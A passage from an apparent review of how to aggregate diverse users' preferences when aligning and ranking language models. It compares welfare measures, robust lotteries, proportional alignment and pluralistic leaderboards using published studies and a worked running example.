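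Borda protects a minority only from options the minority dislikes. If 20% of users need a plain-language answer and rank it first, while everyone else ranks it last, its Borda score is 20%, however badly those users need it.

### Differences between groups on leaderboards

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a study by the research-recruitment company Prolific that tested whether demographic groups prefer different chatbots. The study recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK across 22 groups based on age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The main score for each of the 28 models is its expected total points from one match against each of the other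 27, which is its mean win rate multiplied by 27.

Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older users and had a 95.6% probability of ranking first overall.

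These gaps seem to reflect taste more than harm. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of several places can come from a small difference in win rate. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's account of an earlier release, says the differences were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". In a later review of the transcripts, GPT-4.1 classified 92.6% of conversations as having achieved their purpose. If older users got the help they wanted from Magistral and just liked Gemini's manner better, Magistral's lower rank among them is not alarming.

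That 92.6% is itself an average, so the failures could be concentrated in one group. A language model also produced the figure by reading transcripts, and about 13% of the conversations concerned health, where both the user and the model can accept a wrong answer. The participants' votes help little, because 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, against 10% for the overall winner. Either the models were equally safe, or ordinary conversations gave people nothing to judge safety by.

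The statistical model may also miss harm to some groups. It adds separate adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and pulls small or uncertain adjustments towards zero to avoid reading too much into noise. But it has no adjustment for combinations of these traits, so it could fail to detect an AI model that served only older Hispanic users badly. Prolific also publishes a consistency score, which is highest for AI models whose scores vary least between groups, so one that every group disliked equally would score very well.

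Language may be a more worrying divide. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) sorted public LMArena votes by prompt language. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two different language groups drawn at random in proportion to their size had opposite majorities 42–47% of the time. The split was usually between English and languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian. The maximal lottery on the pooled votes put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose win rate was noticeably lower among users of some languages than among others.

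The votes don't distinguish a model that misunderstands a question in Polish, and so fails the person asking, from one whose tone that person dislikes. People writing in different languages may also ask about different things. Khalaf and colleagues chose the five pairs because disagreement was greatest there, so the reversal rates are not typical. They propose a lottery that maximises the win rate in the worst-served group.

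### Welfare in PRISM and Community Alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes ratings as well as choices, so it gives some indication of how much people gain or lose. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

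The researchers then simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone, picking the one their members rated highest on average. They measured how other people rated that model. Some panels were representative samples of 10 to 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Small panels tended to choose worse models, and panels drawn from one group tended to lower the welfare of people outside it.

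In the US, the population as a whole tended to do better when 100 white participants chose than when 100 representative participants chose, but non-white participants did worse. The average rose because the larger group's gains outweighed the smaller group's losses. Comparing the panels by average rating would therefore favor the one that left the minority worse off.

Kirk and colleagues also found that no model satisfied most people. The most popular model in the US was rated highest of the four on screen only 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. That figure does not show harm, because the other 55% includes cases where someone rated the popular model 88 and another model 90.

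The drop for non-white participants is harder to classify. The study steered people towards values and controversial subjects, so a low rating might mean that an answer was insulting or only that the rater disagreed with it. The researchers warn that slider ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are. They also warn that preferences can conflict with a person's own interests, as when people want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can hurt them.

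More recent work defines harm against an explicit baseline. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare a model that chooses between two responses with one that flips a coin. If $\Delta_i$ is how much better the first response is for person *i*, and *P* is the model's probability of choosing it, the person's welfare is

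$$W_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_i\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

averaged over all the questions the model faces. A person with a negative total would be better off with the coin.

On a single question, this baseline counts too many people as harmed. If the only choice in the running example is between A and B, a model that always picks A gives each majority user +0.5 and each minority user −4. A model that always picks B gives each majority user −0.5 and each minority user +4, so the 70 people in the majority count as harmed even though B is the better option. The measure is more useful over many questions, because wins and losses offset each other and only people who keep losing stay below zero.

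Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual utilities for 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses. Some people had negative welfare under ordinary RLHF, meaning they were worse off than with a random choice between two responses. Some had negative welfare even under the model that maximised average utility. The result shows that a single model can systematically go against some people's preferences. Since both responses may be good, this may or may not amount to harm in the ordinary sense.

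In the running example, weak majority preferences override strong minority ones. The researchers in the same study report that this did not generally happen in Community Alignment or in their three other datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. However, they inferred how strongly people felt from how consistently people chose, so they would have missed a minority that felt strongly but chose inconsistently, perhaps because it found the answers hard to read.

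### Safety ratings by group

Safety ratings come closer to measuring harm, because raters answer questions about it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) gathered more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations from raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. According to the paper, researchers still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed questions.

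For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 57% for personal harm and 53% for harm to others, where 50% would mean no difference. These gaps are modest, so demographic labels only partly identify who objects to an image.

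Modest gaps between groups can still change whether an image is judged safe. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged the scores of each five. When the group was Black, Latino or South Asian, its raters were likely to judge 24 to 28 of the 450 images chosen to test for bias (about 6%) unsafe while everyone else judged them safe. Existing checks would not have caught many of these images. Trained policy raters and two automated classifiers all passed 307 of the 450, and all three often missed bias that the diverse raters reported.

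This is better evidence of harm than a difference in leaderboard rank, although it concerns perceived harm. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary users see such images, because the researchers took them from a contest to provoke unsafe output and prioritized those that earlier raters had disagreed about.

Groups may also use a harm scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image made from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory". On a scale from 0 to 4, the most common score was 4 among East Asian women, 3 among white women and 2 in each of the other four groups. The East Asian women might have found the image more upsetting, or they might give the top score more readily.

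Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied how such differences affect users, using judgements from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. In each simulation they drew a team of 20 moderators and let one randomly chosen member decide whether to remove each comment. Then they measured how much toxicity this removed according to each group's own ratings.

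Black respondents got the least protection of any racial group, with reductions of 10.6% to 13.5% across four realistic kinds of moderator pool. Reductions were 9.3% to 11.4% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. Both gaps remained when the pool matched the US population.

Measuring the outcome by perceived toxicity matters because people can want a comment removed without being hurt by it. Women and Asian respondents asked for more removals than men and white respondents, but did not find the comments more toxic. Their votes partly expressed a view about what platforms should allow. The simulations leave out the harm to people whose comments are removed.

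Majority voting made the gaps harder to close. With a single random moderator, LGB respondents caught up with everyone else once about 40% of the pool was LGB. When five moderators voted on each comment, it took about 70%, although Chen and Lee estimated many of the votes because few people had rated the same comment. More LGB moderators were needed because a minority view rarely wins a vote. If 10% of moderators would remove a comment, one chosen at random removes it 10% of the time, but a majority of five removes it less than 1% of the time. A developer who replaces split votes with majority labels before training a reward model discards minority judgements in the same way.

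## Welfare measures that give weight to the worst off

Average utility rises when a majority's small gains outweigh a minority's large losses, and the average alone does not show those losses. Some welfare measures address this by counting a gain for someone badly off as worth more than the same gain for someone well off. Others count only the welfare of the worst-off group.

### From the average to the minimum

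The minimum rates an option by the utility of the person or group it serves worst. Nash welfare (after the mathematician John Nash) multiplies everyone's utilities together. Both belong to the family of power means, which Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use to compare voting rules:

$$W_p(a) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting *p* to 1 gives the average utility. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the *n*th root of the product of utilities, which ranks options by Nash welfare. As *p* falls without limit, the formula approaches the lowest utility. The table applies the formula to the three chatbots and to a fourth option that is worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the other half.

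| *p* | Measure | A | B | C | 3 for half, 1 for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 4.2 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | Between average and Nash | 2.9 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.87 |
| 0 | Nash welfare | 0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.73 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.50 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

B comes first in every row, so here the measures disagree only about second place. C has a slightly lower average than A but overtakes it once *p* drops below about 0.88, because A gives the minority nothing.

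For comparison with the last column, an option worth 2 to everyone scores 2 in every row. The two options tie on the average, and they also tie in a head-to-head vote, since half the users prefer each. The equal option scores higher in every row except the average. Under Nash welfare, the luckier half would need 4 instead of 3 to make up for the other half getting only 1. At *p* = −1, no amount would be enough. Votes therefore can't settle the choice of *p*, because it is a choice about how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

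A developer who has votes but no utilities can apply the same idea to win rates. If $w_g(a)$ is option *a*'s win rate among the voters in group *g*, its worst-group win rate is

$$\min_g\, w_g(a)$$

In the running example, B has a mean win rate of 50% in the majority and 100% in the minority, so its worst-group win rate is 50%. A and C each score 0%, because each comes last in one of the groups. Like any win rate, this measure does not reflect the size of a loss, so A would still score 0% if it were only a tenth of a point worse than C for the minority.

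### What each measure has to compare

These measures need different information about people, and none of them can be computed from anonymous votes.

| Measure | What must be comparable between people | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | The size of gains and losses | Utilities with a common unit |
| Nash welfare | Nothing, but each person needs a meaningful zero | Utilities measured from that zero |
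| Other power means | Gains, losses and levels | Utilities with a common unit and zero |
| Minimum | Levels, to tell who is worse off | Utilities that can be ranked across people |
| Worst-group win rate | No utilities, but win rates in different groups count as equivalent | Votes with group labels |

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that allowing such comparisons is the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem.

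Ranking options by Nash welfare doesn't require raters' utilities to share a common scale. Dividing the minority's utilities by four gives A a higher average utility than B, but it multiplies every option's Nash welfare by the same factor, so the order stays the same. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) lists this scale invariance among the properties that make Nash welfare attractive. However, the ranking depends heavily on where zero is set. Adding 20 points to each minority utility changes no votes, but it gives A higher Nash welfare than B. The minimum is just as sensitive to the zero, as an earlier example showed.

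Nash welfare is also hard to estimate when some people get almost nothing. Ge and colleagues show how to approximate it from a few summary statistics, such as the mean and the mean square of utilities. If utilities lie between 2 and 8, these two statistics bound the error at about 4%. If they lie between 0.1 and 10, which allows some people to get almost nothing, the bound is too loose to be useful.

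Rankings alone still allow an educated guess about which option is best. Armstrong and Mattei assume that each person's utility for each option is an independent draw from the same distribution. They prove that, with many voters, the best rule for any finite *p* gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. For Nash welfare, the points for each place are the expected logarithm of the utility of the option ranked there. With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, first, second and third place get −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6 points, which is equivalent to awarding 3, 2 and 0.

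The Borda count, which awards 2, 1 and 0 points, gives A 140 and B 130. The Nash points give B 230 and A 210, because they penalise last place more heavily. The same rankings can therefore favour A or B depending on the welfare measure. As *p* falls towards the minimum, the best rule approaches counting how often people rank an option last. But the assumption of independent draws rules out lasting groups with shared tastes, which are the reason for worrying about minorities.

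### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues tested on film reviews, applies the minimum to training. It fits a separate reward model to each group's votes, then trains the language model π to make the lowest group average as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[r_g(x,y)\right] - \lambda \cdot \text{drift}(\pi)\right\}$$

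Here $r_g(x,y)$ is group *g*'s reward for response *y* to prompt *x*. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) says this approach has become the de facto way to handle diverse preferences fairly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between training methods and social choice are not yet settled practice.

The formula compares reward levels between groups, but votes determine each group's rewards only up to an arbitrary constant. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring each group's gain over a common baseline, which cancels the constants. If C is the baseline, A changes the two groups' utilities by +2 and −4, and B changes them by +1 and +4. B has the higher minimum, whatever the constants are. The groups' utilities still need a common unit, and the result now depends on the choice of baseline.

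### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues bring concern for the worst-served group to leaderboards without using utilities. Their robust lottery starts from the maximal lottery, the random mixture that no option beats on average in a majority vote. A maximal lottery depends on how many votes each group happened to cast. A robust lottery instead has to do well under any mix of groups within a stated range. If $P_g(q \text{ beats } b)$ is the win rate of mixture *q* against option *b* in group *g*, the aim is to find

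$$\max_{q}\;\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\;\min_{b}\;\sum_g w_g\,P_g(q \text{ beats } b)$$

The set 𝒲 contains every mix of groups that can be reached by moving at most a fraction ρ of the population's weight between groups. When ρ is 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. When ρ is 1, any mix is possible, so the lottery is judged by how well it does for a population made up entirely of the group least satisfied with it.

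The guaranteed win rate can't exceed 50%, because an opponent can always tie by using the same lottery. It reaches 50% only if a single lottery is unbeatable under every allowed mix.

In the running example, the robust lottery is 100% A as long as ρ is below 0.2, because A keeps its majority. If ρ is 0.3, the minority could make up as much as 60% of users, and the lottery becomes 83% A and 17% B, with a guaranteed win rate of 42%. If any mix of the two groups is possible, the lottery is half A and half B, with a guaranteed win rate of 25%. Half the time, minority users then get A, which is worthless to them, even though B would give everyone at least 5. The votes don't show that B is a good compromise, so the method treats the two groups' objections as equally serious.

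Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on LMArena votes from April to July 2025. They kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. The maximal lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also gave some probability to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

On votes held back for testing, widening the range of mixes raised the win rate in the worst-served language group and lowered it modestly in the best-served one. It also made the results more stable. The ordinary maximal lottery's win rate was about six percentage points lower on the held-back votes than on the votes used to compute it, but at ρ = 1 the gap was about two points.

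Some comparisons between languages rest on very few votes. Users disagreed most across languages about Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4. Chinese, Polish and Russian users preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, while English users preferred Opus 4. But there were only 5 votes in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish, so chance could account for part of the reversal.

### Changes that leave nobody worse off

A developer could avoid choosing between welfare measures by making only changes that lower none of them. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, define such changes using stochastic dominance. A new model dominates the old one for a user if the user's expected utility is at least as high under every set of utilities consistent with their ranking. Equivalently, for every *k*, the user is at least as likely as before to get one of their top *k* responses.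 If this holds for every user, nobody's expected utility falls, so the average, Nash welfare and the minimum of those expected utilities can't fall either.

The method shifts probability from one response to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high. Suppose a model gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Everyone prefers B to C, so all of C's probability can move to B. The groups disagree about A, so its probability stays the same. The model then gives A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which raises expected utility from 5 to 5.33 for the majority and from 4 to 5.33 for the minority.

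Dominance protects the starting point, however bad it is. If the old model always gave A, dominance would rule out any change, because every change would make the majority worse off.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a plane. Both simulated judges preferred short paths, but only one preferred paths that avoided grey regions. The starting policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both judges' preferences. The table gives each judge's change in reward, in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward, and how often each judge preferred the new path to an old one.

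| Method | Reward, judge 1 | Reward, judge 2 | Win rate, judge 1 | Win rate, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the judges' true rewards, combined | +0.84 | −0.40 | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| Self-play on preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | 69.2% | 72.1% |

Only the last method, stochastic dominance, helped both judges. Averaging the judges' win rates gives 68.7% for self-play, which made one judge worse off, and 70.7% for stochastic dominance, so a pooled win rate would barely distinguish the two methods. Protecting both judges meant a smaller total gain, as stochastic dominance improved their combined reward by 1.09 standard deviations and self-play by 1.77. The test involved two judges and a robot, and unanimous agreement about responses would be much rarer among thousands of chatbot users.

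*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies stochastic dominance to a language model's safety costs instead of to people. It requires the whole distribution of costs to be no worse than a reference model's, which guards against rare disasters but not against harm to a particular group.

### Proportional shares

Proportional alignment aims to return each group's favourite response in proportion to the group's size. The purest version, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and returns that person's first choice. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that no method can reproduce random dictatorship from pairwise win rates, because populations with different first choices can produce the same win rates.

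Win rates do set an upper limit on each response's share of first choices. People who rank a response first vote for it against every rival, so their share can't exceed its worst head-to-head win rate, $u_i$. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to that limit:

$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

In the running example, the limits are 70% for A, 30% for B and 0% for C, which equal the shares of first choices. The method also recovers these shares in the earlier voting cycle, with 40% for X, 35% for Y and 25% for Z. The match is usually looser when there are many responses. A developer needs no group labels to use this method.

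Giving a minority its share of responses doesn't give it a fair share of welfare. The table shows what different mixtures of A and B are worth in the running example.

| Rule | Mixture | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% A | 6.0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Proportional alignment | 70% A, 30% B | 5.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Robust lottery, any mix of groups | 50% A, 50% B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
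| Stochastic dominance, from equal shares | 33% A, 67% B | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Average or Nash welfare | 100% B | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |

Minority users are worse off under proportional alignment than if everyone always got C, which is worth 4 to them. The method uses only first choices, so it doesn't account for B being nearly as good as A for the majority.

Proportional alignment also conflicts with majority rule, which would give all the probability to a Condorcet winner and none to other people's favourites. Kim and colleagues added a setting that gradually shifts the method between the two, and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF's choice beat a random film 77.8% of the time, but it never recommended some groups' favourites. The fully proportional version won only 59.9% of the time, but gave every favourite at least 49% of its proportional share.

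They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on data in which simulated users wanted different styles of answer. For each style, they divided its share of responses by the share of users who wanted it. The lowest ratio rose from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50 under their method, while the win rate fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%. When users differed in expertise, the lowest ratio barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the responses, so these results show that the method runs on a language model but provide little evidence about real users.

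### Counting losses more than gains

A concave transformation of utility gives a point more weight when it goes to someone who has little than when it goes to someone who has a lot. Nash welfare does this by averaging the logarithms of people's utilities. A developer can also count losses below some acceptable level more heavily than gains above it.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, used such a curve to combine separate reward scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. With the settings they chose, it is

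$$f(r) = \begin{cases}\ln(r+1) & \text{if } r > 0\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0\end{cases}$$

The transformation was applied only to the harmlessness scores. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. The raw scores add up to 1 for each answer. After the transformation, the first answer's total is −2 and the second's is 0.91.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, another small language model, with and without the curve, and had a language model judge the results. Excluding ties, the version trained with the curve won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so counting each tie as half a win reduces the 75% to 61%.

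The result depended heavily on the settings. When the researchers removed the extra penalty for harmful answers but kept the logarithm, the model's win rate on helpfulness fell to 7% because it often dodged questions. When they kept the penalty but removed the logarithm, its win rates were 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. The penalty seems to have mattered more than the logarithm's diminishing returns.

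This experiment balances two qualities of an answer rather than the interests of two groups of people. To protect a minority, a developer would have to transform each group's utility before averaging. Transforming a single pooled score would leave the ranking of responses unchanged, because the curve always rises. In the running example, applying the same curve to each group's gains and losses from a level of 4, then averaging, gives −1.63 for A, 0.97 for B and 0 for C. The method needs a meaningful zero, which a reward model fitted to comparisons doesn't have.

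### Who draws the groups

Any measure of the worst-off group depends on how users are divided into groups. If four age groups each had the same 70–30 split between majority and minority users as the whole population, A would win 70% of its comparisons in every group, and the worst-group win rate would be the same as the overall win rate.

One reply is to protect many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as Polish speakers, older people and beginners. Ten overlapping groups can have up to 1,024 combinations, so treating each combination separately would quickly exhaust the data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids this with a method that learns from one comparison per user and can respond differently to people in different groups. For every listed group, the method comes close to guaranteeing that no fixed lottery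 would beat the model on average. The data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method was trained on one simulated comparison per person, and welfare was measured with held-out ratings. For the worst-off group, the best fixed choice gave on average 1.08 times as much welfare as the method did, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. The group therefore got roughly 93% of what its best fixed choice would have given it under the method, and 78% under Nash learning. The guarantee covers only groups that someone has listed. It also has the same worst-case limit as before, so at a choice sharpness of 5 a group could still get as little as 40% of its best available welfare.

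### Small groups and noisy minimums

The minimum win rate across groups comes from whichever group looks worst, and small groups often look bad by chance. Suppose ten groups all have a true win rate of 50%, with 100 votes from each. The lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 42% on average, and a developer who trained on that figure would be correcting a gap that is due to chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to protect small groups, served the minority worse as it shrank. The two groups came close to parity only once the minority reached about 20% of the population. When the minority was smaller, the method had too little data to learn what that group wanted.

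Their remedy is to learn from all raters which features of a response people care about, and then to learn from each group only how much weight it gives each feature. People who disagree about length may still agree about grammar, so the majority's votes help train the minority's reward model. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, the method raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF. It should help less if a minority cares about something that nobody else notices.

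Developers could also collect more feedback from the groups they understand least. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes allocating human feedback across user types according to how much the feedback would improve the data on each type's preferences, and applies a welfare measure to those improvements.

Guarding against sampling error may do nothing for the worst off. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for the ρ needed to cover sampling error in the groups' shares. For the 37,109 Arena votes in four languages, it gives about 0.025 at 95% confidence. That would not help the minority in the running example, which gets a share of the lottery only when ρ exceeds 0.2. Setting ρ much higher than sampling error requires is a judgement about fairness.

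### When a few people can hold back everyone else

Maximizing the minimum can require large sacrifices for small gains. Suppose 999 users get 10 points of welfare from one option and 5 from another, while one user gets 3 from the first and 4 from the second. The second option has the higher minimum, so it is chosen, and 999 people lose five points each so that one person can gain one.

This objection is strong against the strict minimum but weak against giving the worst off *some* extra weight. Nash welfare ranks the first option higher, and a power mean ranks the second higher only once *p* drops to about −14. A flaw in Nash welfare is that the product is zero if anyone gets zero, however well everyone else does. Another compromise is to choose the highest average among the options that leave nobody below a set floor. Only people who would fall below the floor can then veto an option, but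 someone has to decide where the floor is.

The majority may also be the worst-off group. If everyone gets B, each majority user has a utility of 5 and each minority user has 8. A developer who could mix responses and wanted to maximize the lowest expected utility would therefore switch to one third A and two thirds B. This raises each majority user's expected utility by a third of a point and lowers each minority user's by 2.67 points.

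### Preferences that may deserve no weight

Some users want a chatbot to insult an ethnic group or explain how to hurt someone. A win rate counts these preferences in proportion to the number of people who hold them, which usually makes them harmless. Measures that protect small groups can give these preferences much more influence. If 5% of users want abusive answers, proportional alignment aims to make 5% of answers abusive. Under stochastic dominance, if a model already gives abusive answers, a single user who prefers them can prevent the developer from training the model to stop.

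Defenders of these measures can answer that a developer should exclude such responses before aggregating. That seems right, and developers already treat many dangerous requests this way. But then the measure can't stand alone, because someone has to separate a minority's legitimate interests from a wish to harm others, and the votes look the same in both cases. Measuring welfare by people's interests, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do with stakes, would help, because wanting to see someone insulted is at most a weak interest, but it also requires a theory of what is good for people.

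### One decision or many

Protecting the worst off in every decision can leave everyone worse off over time. Suppose that for each prompt a developer can choose an answer that gives 70% of users a value of 3 and the rest a value of 1, or an answer that gives everyone a value of 2. A developer who maximizes the minimum value always chooses the second. If the people who lose out vary at random from prompt to prompt, always choosing the first would give each user an average of about 2.4 per prompt in the long run, rather than 2.

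If the same 30% lose every time, they get 1 per prompt instead of 2, and the argument for using the average no longer holds. A developer can handle both cases by adding up each person's utility over many prompts before applying the minimum or Nash welfare. The measure then penalizes losses that keep falling on the same people, but not losses that even out. This requires data on the same users across prompts, or at least on the same groups, though group averages can hide individuals who always lose.

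Adding up each group's utility across responses first is reasonable when later gains can make up for earlier losses, as with answers that are slightly too long, but less so when one bad answer does lasting damage. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) takes the stricter approach of applying its version of the power means to actual outcomes rather than expected ones. The mixture of one third A and two thirds B gives both groups an expected utility of 5.33. But the minority gets nothing whenever A comes up, so the worst-off group's utility averages 3.33 over the actual responses. Always giving B is better by that standard, because the worst-off group gets 5 every time.

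## When users can choose among several models

In most of the examples so far, everyone has received the same model or the same random mixture of models, but in practice people can often choose their own model. If the minority users in the running example can use B while the majority uses A, a 70–30 vote between the two no longer decides what anyone gets, and welfare depends on which models are available.

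### The value of a set

If every user picks the model that is best for them, the value of a set *S* is the average of each person's highest utility within it:

$$V(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{a\in S}\,u_i(a)$$

(When choices are inconsistent, the log-sum takes the place of the maximum if the inconsistency reflects changing tastes.)

| Models on offer | Each of the 70 gets | Each of the 30 gets | Average utility |
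|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| A and C | 6 | 4 | 5.4 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| B and C | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| A and B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |

Offering users both A and C is worth less than offering B alone, so a choice of two models can be worse than one good model. Offering both A and B is worth the most, including more than the robust lottery's half-and-half mixture of the same two models, which is worth only 5.1 because people often get the model they like less.

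Letting users choose also settles part of the dispute about comparing utilities between people. Offering both A and B gives everyone their favourite, so no other set could be better for anyone, whatever scale their utilities are on. Utilities need to be compared between people only when someone has to decide which models to leave out.

A ranking designed to find the best single model can be a poor guide to the best set. Suppose a near-copy of A is added to the three chatbots. A and its copy have mean win rates of 63% each, against 53% for B, so they take the top two places. Someone who tries only the top two gets no real choice, and the pair is worth 4.2, the same as A alone.

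### Leaderboards that represent groups

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab and colleagues ask how a leaderboard should rank models if users try the top few and keep the one they like best. They compare two populations of users ranking the same six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second has ten equal-sized groups with more varied tastes. Model 1 is the favourite of half the users, model 2 of 30% and model 3 of 20%, and everyone ranks model 6 fourth.

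In both populations, the lower-numbered model wins each of the fifteen head-to-head comparisons by 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from 1 to 6. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

We could tell these populations apart by collecting two votes from each user, but not from win rates alone. Suppose each user compares model 1 with model 6, and then model 2 with model 6. In the first population, 60% of users vote against model 6 both times and 40% vote for it both times. In the second, 20% vote against it both times and 80% vote against it once.

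The researchers borrow a condition called local stability from work on electing committees. A set of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything in the set. Writing $W_k$ for the set,

$$\max_{a\notin W_k}\;\Pr_i\left[\,i \text{ prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W_k\,\right]\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}$$

They require a leaderboard to meet this condition at every cut-off. In the first population, the Bradley-Terry ranking meets it for the top one and the top two. It fails for the top three, four and five, because 40% of users prefer model 6 to everything above it, which exceeds the limits of 33%, 25% and 20%. Moving model 6 to second place would correct all three failures.

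Local stability protects a group only when the list is long enough. The 30 minority users in the running example exceed the limit only when the list has at least four models, so a top two of A and its near-copy counts as stable. A 5% minority has no guarantee in a list of 20 or fewer. Like a win rate, local stability ignores how strongly people prefer one model to another.

To find a stable list of *k* models, the researchers fill the places in rounds. In the first round, they fill about half of them. They compute a random mixture of shortlists that works well for the whole population, then pick the shortlist from that mixture that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. Roughly, a user is satisfied if the best model on the chosen shortlist is at least as good for them as the best model on a quarter of the shortlists in the mixture. The next round fills half of the remaining places in the same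 way, but considers only users who are still dissatisfied, and so on. To produce a full ranking, the researchers compute lists of one, two, four, eight and more models and join them, leaving out repeats.

A proof shows that at most about 16/*k* of users will prefer any one excluded model to everything on a list of *k*. This bound is informative only when *k* exceeds 16, and combining the lists into a ranking makes it four times weaker. A simpler version adds one model at a time, choosing each for the users who are still dissatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee but did slightly better in tests.

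One test used the top 20 models in a public set of Arena votes, with a separate Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category represented a group of users, sized by its share of the votes, and each simulated user had the group's ranking with some random changes. When users varied little within groups, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed at the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it failed only at the top five. With high variation, it passed at every cut-off because no large group agreed on an excluded model. Both versions of the new method passed at every cut-off in all three cases.

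The simulation takes its category rankings from real votes but models the user populations. It assumes that each prompt category has its own users with settled preferences, so someone who asks for both code and poems would count as two people. The simulation shows that the failures could plausibly occur on a real leaderboard, but it does not measure how many Arena users they affect.

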